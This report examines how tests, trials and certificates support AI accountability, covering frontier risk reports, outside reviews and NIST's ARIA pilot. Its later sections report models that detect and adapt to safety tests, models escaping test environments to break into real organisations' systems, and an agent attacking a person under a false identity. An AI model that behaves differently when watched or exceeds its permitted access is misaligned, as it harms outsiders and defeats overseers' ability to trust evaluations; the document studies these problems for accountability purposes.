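# Real-world testing of AI systems as a basis for accountability, compared with model evaluations and certification

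## What accountability asks of a test, a trial or a certificate

Real-world testing of an AI system means trying it out for a limited time, for its intended purpose, with real users or affected people and outside a laboratory. Developers also test the underlying model on set tasks before release, testers probe finished applications in copies of the live system, and certification bodies check a product or an organisation against a written standard. Buyers and regulators use the results to decide whether to buy, permit or restrict a system, and many also hope to use them to hold someone to account when the system does harm. That takes more than good evidence, because nobody may be required to act on the results of even a thorough trial.

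### Accountability as a relation

In politics, "accountability" often means good conduct in general. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about the institutions of the European Union, gave the word a narrower sense that writers on AI have since borrowed. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor answers to, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional tribunal or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The obligation can come from law or a contract, or the actor can take it on voluntarily.

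Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough for accountability, but Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is merely volunteering information. The forum need not use the sanction, or even have the power to impose it. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can read its findings and put pressure on the minister. Kun (2025) applies the same model to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?* and states more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun also adds a final step, in which the developer changes the system, because accountability is meant to improve later conduct.

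Transparency does not meet this definition. A company that publishes its test results gives possible forums information they can use, but no particular forum has to examine the results, and the company does not have to reply to anyone who does.

The definition also requires an actor, and with AI there may be too many candidates or none. Bovens calls having too many the problem of many hands. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave nobody who could answer to a forum. They applied 20 diagnostic questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions they associate with such a void. In the incident they examined, the agent had attacked a software maintainer under a constructed human identity, and its operator could not be identified. More testing would not have changed that.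 Their general argument draws on 15 published papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. OpenClaw, which they studied through three public documents, only illustrates the argument and cannot show how common such voids are.

### A good test with nobody answerable

Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool that reads notes from the emergency desk and ranks patients by urgency. The vendor ran it on 5,000 past cases, and its ranking matched senior doctors' in 96% of them. The test was careful and the figure is accurate. In the third month, the tool ranks a woman with a blood infection as low priority, and she waits four hours and suffers lasting harm.

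The company points out that it never promised a particular error rate, and that a nurse could have overruled the ranking. The hospital replies that it relied on the company's test. The woman's family asks for the test results and learns that nobody is required to share them. Nobody had decided beforehand how many missed emergencies would be too many, so even the full results would not settle whether the tool had failed.

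Suppose the test stays the same, but the purchase contract sets a ceiling on missed emergencies. The company must also give its case-by-case results and error logs to the hospital's safety board, which can question the company's engineers, switch the tool off and reclaim the fee. These arrangements, rather than the test itself, let the board act on the 96% figure and give the company a reason to care what the board concludes.

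Under the EU's AI Act, the company is the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority (European Commission, *Article 3*).

### Evaluations as inputs

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, built a policy on much the same reasoning. In April 2023 it asked the public how to make AI companies accountable and received more than 1,400 comments. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) describes accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". Documents, disclosures and access to the system make independent evaluation possible. Evaluations, including audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), then feed into liability, regulation or market pressure, which create consequences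 for bad results.

Kun gives everyday examples of the pressures that lead companies to accept testing. Makers of networking equipment test their products at an industry-funded laboratory at the University of New Hampshire because customers will not buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some of their devices. Carmakers accept roadworthiness inspections because the law requires them. Kun judges that neither customer demand nor the law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

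NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems in some circumstances, before release and again during use. Commenters had disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records that Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation responded in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that the country should hire more AI engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. The objection has some force on cost and speed, but it doesn't settle who would act on a bad result. A voluntary promise can create accountability in Bovens's sense only if some forum can hold the company to it.

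The NTIA report is now a historical document, since it relied on President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and addressed its recommendations to the federal agencies of that time. Its account of what evaluations are for does not depend on the order or the recommendations.

### Kinds of evidence

People use "test" for procedures that examine different things. A model evaluation examines an AI model through set tasks or probing, outside the setting in which people will use it. For example, the language model inside the triage tool might score well on medical examination questions. That score supports claims about what the model can do and how it compares with other models. As Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains, it does not establish that a product built on the model is fit for use, because the product may still fail once its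 builders add their own data, filters and multi-step conversations. The kind of harm also changes. For example, a model that invents historical facts may invent a refund policy when it is used in a customer-service chatbot.

An application test takes in the whole product, with its data, filters and interface. Singapore AISI, the city-state's AI safety institute, advises testers to reach the system the way users do, to reproduce its memory and connected tools, and to isolate the copy so that tests do not disturb live services. The tasks should match the job. For a medical documentation system that means summaries of real consultations, where a model benchmark might use multiple-choice questions. A good result supports a claim about that product in that configuration. How a tired nurse will treat its rankings at four in the morning remains unknown. (Usage varies between governments: the British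 framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* reserves "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model.)

To find out how the nurse works with the tool, someone has to try it at a working desk. A field trial does this with a planned comparison and measured outcomes. For example, the hospital might use the tool on a randomly chosen half of its shifts, then compare missed emergencies and waiting times on shifts with and without it. The result would support a claim about the tool's effect, at least in that hospital with those staff. Much real-world testing has no comparison group, so it can reveal failures but not show whether patients would have fared better under the old routine.

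A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that may not include a test. The AI Act defines it as a framework in which a provider can develop, train, validate or test a system for a limited time, under an authority's supervision and according to an agreed plan. Some sandboxes elsewhere offer only legal guidance. A company's statement that its product "went through a sandbox" is therefore evidence only that a regulator supervised some of the work. Anyone who wants to know more has to read the plan and the results.

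In certification, an independent body states in writing that a product, process or organisation meets a given standard. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so it contains no error rate for a triage tool. Conformity assessment is a related procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, and in some cases the provider carries it out alone.

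Accreditation is formal recognition that a tester or certifier is competent. It applies to the examiner rather than the system, so an accredited laboratory can still report that a system failed. In the EU, a national notifying authority similarly assesses, designates and monitors the outside bodies that perform conformity assessments. NTIA recommended work on certifying auditors as well as on audit methods. But a competent examiner cannot make up for a weak standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, cites New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit can meet every legal requirement and still be an incomplete assessment of bias. Critics call this "audit-washing" because the audit gives a system credibility it has not earned.

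### Six questions

Six questions bring out how far a given test, trial or certificate supports accountability.

1. What did the test examine? A forum can judge only the conduct that the evidence touches. If the triage company tested a model that it bought from someone else, its score concerns a component, and the company's own work on the product remains unexamined.

2. Under what conditions? A company can answer a complaint by saying that the failure arose in circumstances outside the test. The closer the conditions came to the intended use, the weaker that reply. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) puts fitness for the "intended, likely, or actual deployment context" at the head of its questions for an audit.

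3. Who ran the test, and who paid? Developers know their systems best, and NTIA found their internal methods more mature than those of outsiders. Singapore's AI Verify framework and toolkit lets companies test their own systems. But people who evaluate their own work may be forgiving, and an outside tester who hopes for another contract has a similar temptation.

4. What was the pass mark? Without one, a forum has figures and no agreed basis for judgement, and the company can call almost any figure acceptable afterwards. Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set a mark where no universal standard exists. Testers can name failures that they will not accept at all, or they can compare the system with its earlier version, with human performance or with similar products.

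5. Who saw the results? A forum cannot question what it has not seen. Industry groups told NTIA that compulsory publication would make internal assessments less thorough, which is plausible. It is an argument against publishing everything, though, and a regulator or a buyer can read results in confidence.

6. What followed from a bad result? The answer might be a delayed release, a repair and a new test, a lost contract, a fine or nothing. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) cites a warning from one company that disclosure rules without consequences can be a "decoy". Where no bad result has yet occurred, it is enough for Bovens that one could have had consequences.

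Good answers to some of these questions do not guarantee good answers to the rest. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes the general point that more account-giving does not always mean more debate or sanctions, or the reverse. A developer may publish hundreds of pages of results that no authority can act on. A regulator may also suspend a licence based on a very short file.

### What a clean record can show

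Test reports often state that a system went through some number of trials without a failure. A rule from medical statistics gives the most that such a record supports. Let p be the chance of failure in a single trial. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

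If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, p, is about 3/n. This follows from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and it takes 3,000 to support "below 0.1%". One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

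In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule, which they took from a 1983 paper and recommended for samples larger than 30. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a death or lost limb from a major vascular injury. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The true risk may have been far lower, but the smaller series included too few operations to show it.

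Tests of AI systems need far more prompts to give good evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works with 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark of harmful requests. If none of the 520 produces a harmful answer, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 0.6%. By Kaur's figures, that result is nearly 14 times more likely if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, which is solid evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times more likely at 0.05% than at 0.1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure.

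All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble later use. Three hundred rewordings of one chest-pain case are closer to one trial than to 300. Trials with 300 adults seen in the daytime support no bound for children at night, and if the company replaces the model in March, the February trials concern an earlier product. Kaur treats resemblance to deployment as a separate condition that a larger n does not help to meet. The rule also counts only the failures that somebody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked for harm. If the hospital's trial stops following patients when they leave the emergency desk, it will count a triage error discovered two days later on another ward as a success.

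## Model evaluations before release: the frontier developers in 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run model evaluations before releasing new models. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or planning laboratory work. Behaviour tests examine what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its user or exceeds its instructions to finish a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published risk ratings based on such evaluations several times in 2026, and outside reviewers recorded objections to some of them.

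### The case for testing first

A model evaluation can reveal a risk before anyone is harmed, whereas a field trial of a triage tool reveals missed emergencies only after the tool has missed some. In April 2026, without needing an attack as evidence, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was good enough at finding and exploiting serious software flaws to justify limiting access to selected defenders, as Verma and Tkeshelashvili recount in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

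Evaluations can also test for dangers that no real-world trial could include. Nobody would give a model to people planning a poisoning to see how much it helped them, but a tester can pose as a poisoner in every run. The whole sample then consists of a request that ordinary users might make once in ten million conversations. The result estimates how often the model helps when someone makes the request, but not how often people will make it.

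Testers can also give the same tasks to one model after another. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes trends in the results. A hospital could hardly repeat a trial 30 times with the same patients. However, repeating the same tasks becomes less useful as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document. Once models score near the maximum, a test cannot distinguish a model that just reaches a danger level from one far beyond it.

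### From test results to a risk rating

Anthropic publishes its conclusions in Risk Reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy it wrote for itself. The reports appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the 186-page August report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5.

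A long-standing objection to testing only before a public launch is that staff may already have used the model inside the company for months, and it can do damage there. A report that covers unreleased models addresses this objection. According to its list of publications, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing risk. Anthropic now also describes a review before its own staff start using a model.

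Test scores are only part of the evidence behind a rating. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its overall rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developer did not intend, on eight claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment that includes behaviour tests. Other claims concern safeguards that would limit the harm from a misaligned model.

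A critic can attack such an argument one claim at a time, which is useful to any forum. The structure also lets the developer respond to a bad result on a behaviour test by relying more on its safeguards and keeping the same rating. Only a reader who knows the evidence behind each claim can judge whether that is reasonable.

In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", though with less confidence. According to ai.rud.is, it also gave a worse rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content. The gap was in the protections around the model, so tests of the model alone would not have exposed it.

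Anthropic also lists changes to two thresholds since its previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. A forum cannot hold a company to a threshold that the company is free to change between reports, even though it may have good reasons to revise the threshold as it learns more.

A developer may restrict access to a model even when it rates the overall risk as very low. In its April risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It restricted access because the model's skill at hacking raised a separate problem of misuse.

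### Where outside evaluators come in

An outside evaluator can test a model before release, review the developer's written argument, or examine records inside the company. METR did all three in 2026. It ran pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and reviewed several of Anthropic's reports.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, according to the Associated Press journalists Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Companies do provide access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to access their models, and a company that dislikes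 one review can decline the next.

METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report shows what a critical reader can add without much special access. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how its models performed in internal use. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

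METR nonetheless agreed with the rating because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key domains. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. A forum that looked only at the conclusions would have seen that the two organisations agreed, but missed that METR found Anthropic's case inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review had some effect even though METR had no power to order a change.

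The terms of access varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report when they wrote their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, readers of reviews published on such terms cannot know whether a company has blocked others.

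### How fast research was accelerating

In November METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to understand each one. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

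The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress, or its models' scores depended less on tuning for benchmarks than its competitors' did.

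METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Improvement on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it.

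In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private report. The company's best guess in that report was slightly under two, and it suspected that even this was too high, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani).

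METR's estimate does not by itself prove the August sentence false. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, AI alone raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic knew the figure might exceed two but told readers of the public report only that it had not reached two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic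 acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### Conclusions without the evidence

The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment opens with that disclosure. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

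That reason deserves some weight, because if the data show which methods speed up research, publishing them could speed up what METR was worried about. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about parts of it. A second outside team might interpret the same data differently, but none has the data. In Brinsa's summary, METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report and subpoena Anthropic if necessary. Letting a legislature or regulator read the report confidentially would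 avoid most of the harm from publication and give the evidence to a body that can compel answers.

### When a model suspects a test

All the evaluations so far rely on a model behaving in a test much as it will in use. But a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is probably in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to the AIAIAI.FYI news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

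The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that, in 96% of cases in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The result accompanies the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Some algebra shows why this weakens the step from test to use. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share s of test runs, and that it behaves badly at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it does not. Testers then observe a failure rate of

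s·a + (1 − s)·b.

In real use the model may suspect a test less often, in a share u of cases, and the failure rate there is

u·a + (1 − u)·b.

The second rate exceeds the first by (s − u)(b − a). The test is therefore a fair guide if the model is equally suspicious in both settings or if suspicion doesn't change its behavior. If the model is more suspicious in tests and behaves better when suspicious, the test understates the risk.

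Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no bad behaviour. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of those trials, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is about 7%.

The institute's figure gives a value for s, for one model in one set of tests. It leaves a, b and u unknown, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test, or that it would behave badly elsewhere. Considering that it might be in a test is also not the same as believing it. The model might often raise the same possibility during ordinary work, in which case the tests resemble ordinary use more closely than 96% suggests. The figure also concerns alignment tests. Recognising a capability test would not let a model solve problems beyond its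 ability, although the model could deliberately underperform.

Measuring u would require records of real use, and estimating b would require tests that the model does not recognise as tests. AIAIAI.FYI advises test builders to make data and tool responses realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal that the situation is a test. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where the work is real. These methods bring evaluation closer to the conditions of real use, but they also introduce some of its dangers.

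### Tests that reached outsiders

In 2026 several cybersecurity tests harmed or intruded on people outside the laboratory. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in a test environment supplied by a third party had left the models connected to the internet.

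None of the three organisations had agreed to take part in a test. A hospital that tries out a triage tool can inform its patients and stop the trial if something goes wrong. Here the testers did not know they were running anything outside the laboratory, so nobody could ask for consent or watch over the people affected. The EU's AI Act has a permission procedure for testing high-risk systems on the public, but it can only work if someone plans the exposure.

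Anthropic found the three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer. They contained evidence that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also entered an outside system without authorisation in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Preparing for an outside review led to the discovery of the fourth incident, which is a point in favour of such reviews. Until then, the test record had understated the number of incidents for about seven months.

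Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test) and said Claude believed the real targets were part of the simulation. As noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* observes, the September assessment contradicts that diagnosis. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but Anthropic now judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A model that believes it is being tested may therefore behave worse, so in the terms used above b − a can be negative.

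A government tester, the AI Security Institute, had a similar failure. It deliberately gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes sustained action against real people, outside the scope of the task. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5. The institute's independence from the developer did not protect the people affected, because the institute itself had chosen to give the agents internet access.

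The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design. It could resume most of its work by 1 October. Anthropic also added real-time monitoring, stronger isolation for tests and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). In both cases the organisation that ran the tests investigated itself and chose its own remedy.

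### Who can act on a bad result

Under its own policy, Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, rates the risk and decides how to respond. The restricted release of Mythos Preview shows that such a policy can lead a company to give something up. But in Bovens's terms, a company that holds itself to its own rules has no forum. METR can publish a disagreement but cannot stop a release.

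The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, separate from its rules for high-risk systems such as medical tools. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them, document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

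The EU first used these powers in response to the test incidents. By 14 October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act's wording can support either reading. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which describes an accidental escape poorly, even though the escapes affected real organisations. A company's duties could also differ between a model already on sale and an early version such as the one in the January incident.

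The US government has acted faster, on a less settled basis. Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

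A forced withdrawal is a heavier sanction than anything METR or the UK institute can impose. But according to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework. A developer that shares a model under it cannot cite a public pass mark, and outsiders cannot tell whether a test result or some other concern led to a withdrawal.

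## NIST's ARIA pilot: the same applications tested in three ways

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, has a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) that tests AI applications and not only the models behind them. It tests each application with scripted prompts, deliberate attacks and sessions with ordinary users. NIST launched a pilot, ARIA 0.1, in May 2024. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

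### Scenarios and testers

The applications were chatbots built on large language models, and each had one or more of three tasks. The application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot in TV Spoilers, respect a user's dietary needs in Meal Planner, and plan a trip without inventing facts in Pathfinder.

These jobs are stand-ins for more serious risks. NIST (2025) told its testers that a leaked spoiler represents the release of private, proprietary or dangerous information, and that an imaginary landmark represents any falsehood that a model states with confidence. Stand-ins let members of the public take part safely, but an application that can withhold the ending of *Friends* may still disclose a medical record.

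At the first level, model testing, an engineer ran fixed prompts. The Meal Planner script had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. They mentioned a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a $50 budget, and asked for the food "the more raw, the better".

At the second level, red teamers tried to break the application's guardrails, the rules about what it must withhold and what it must provide. An application therefore failed if it revealed an ending or if it refused to name an actor's other shows. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran this part in September and October 2024 and opened it to any US resident aged 18 or over. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled.

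At the third level, field testers first chatted freely on a topic of their choice. They then tried each scenario with their own preferences, sending as many messages as they liked, and filled in a questionnaire after each scenario.

### From conversations to an index

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the three levels. They judged, for example, whether the application had answered the request, given out-of-date information or violated a guardrail. On guardrails, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times. They could not decide in another 111 cases, about 15% of these judgements, even though the subjects were as simple as spoilers and recipes.

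As a second kind of evidence, field testers rated qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy on a seven-point scale, and red teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked.

NIST combined both kinds in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which arranges the data as a tree with individual answers at the bottom. The answers to each question give a question score, and the question scores give one score for annotators and one for users. The mean of those two is the score for a testing level, and the index is the highest of the three levels' scores. Most steps use the mean, but field testers' ratings are combined using the median.

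For one Meal Planner application, for example, model testing had no users to survey, so NIST's model testing score is the mean of five annotated items: failure to operate as claimed (9.00), failure to address the request (7.00), guardrail violations (5.33), out-of-date information (4.24) and likely user dissatisfaction (5.95).

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

For red teaming, the annotators' items average 3.74 and the users' items 3.05, which gives 3.39. For field testing, the annotators' items average 3.56. The users' five scores are 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, with a median of 2.03, so the level score is (3.56 + 2.03) / 2, or 2.80. The overall score is then

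max(6.30, 3.39, 2.80) = 6.30.

Taking the maximum is cautious because good results at two levels cannot offset a bad one at the third. But it also means the meal planner's overall score comes entirely from the scripted test and would have been the same even if the field testers had given it perfect marks.

The choice of average also affects the scores. Field testers' five scores for the TV application were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, the field score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.46 and the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55, and red teaming would have become the worst level. "A single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient," NIST's Mark Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. To its credit, NIST published enough of the tree for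 readers to redo these calculations.

### Where the levels disagreed

NIST published scores for three applications. Each had a different task, so the figures below give some indication of how each application performed at different levels, but they cannot be used to rank the applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
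| TV summaries | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The travel planner looked almost faultless in the scripted test, which asked five questions about a trip to Baltimore. Its score for out-of-date information, where higher is worse, was 0 in that test, 2.81 with field testers and 3.18 with red teamers. The script evidently missed problems that appeared when people used the planner.

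The TV application did worst in the field, mainly because of the questionnaires. Users gave it middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, ratings that a scripted test can't collect because it has no users. On the five items that annotators judged at every level, the application did better in the field than in red teaming, averaging 2.88 against 3.74 (lower is better). Users reported no spoilers, although annotators found guardrail violations in the field dialogues. Both may be right, because the questionnaire asked only about spoilers revealed, while withholding permitted information also counted as a violation.

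The order was reversed for the meal planner. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have overlooked faults that annotators caught, that the model may have handled scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may have been unlike real requests. The pilot's results are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. In a dispute, the developer would cite the score of 2.80, while a critic would cite the 6.30.

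All of these differences come from tests with few people. The published scores are based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, and have no estimate of uncertainty. Even if all 19 field testers had used one application without trouble, the calculation behind the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of users who might have a problem at about 15%. NIST always meant the pilot to be small. It had planned field tests with hundreds or thousands of people for the programme as a whole, according to a summary by ML Strategies.

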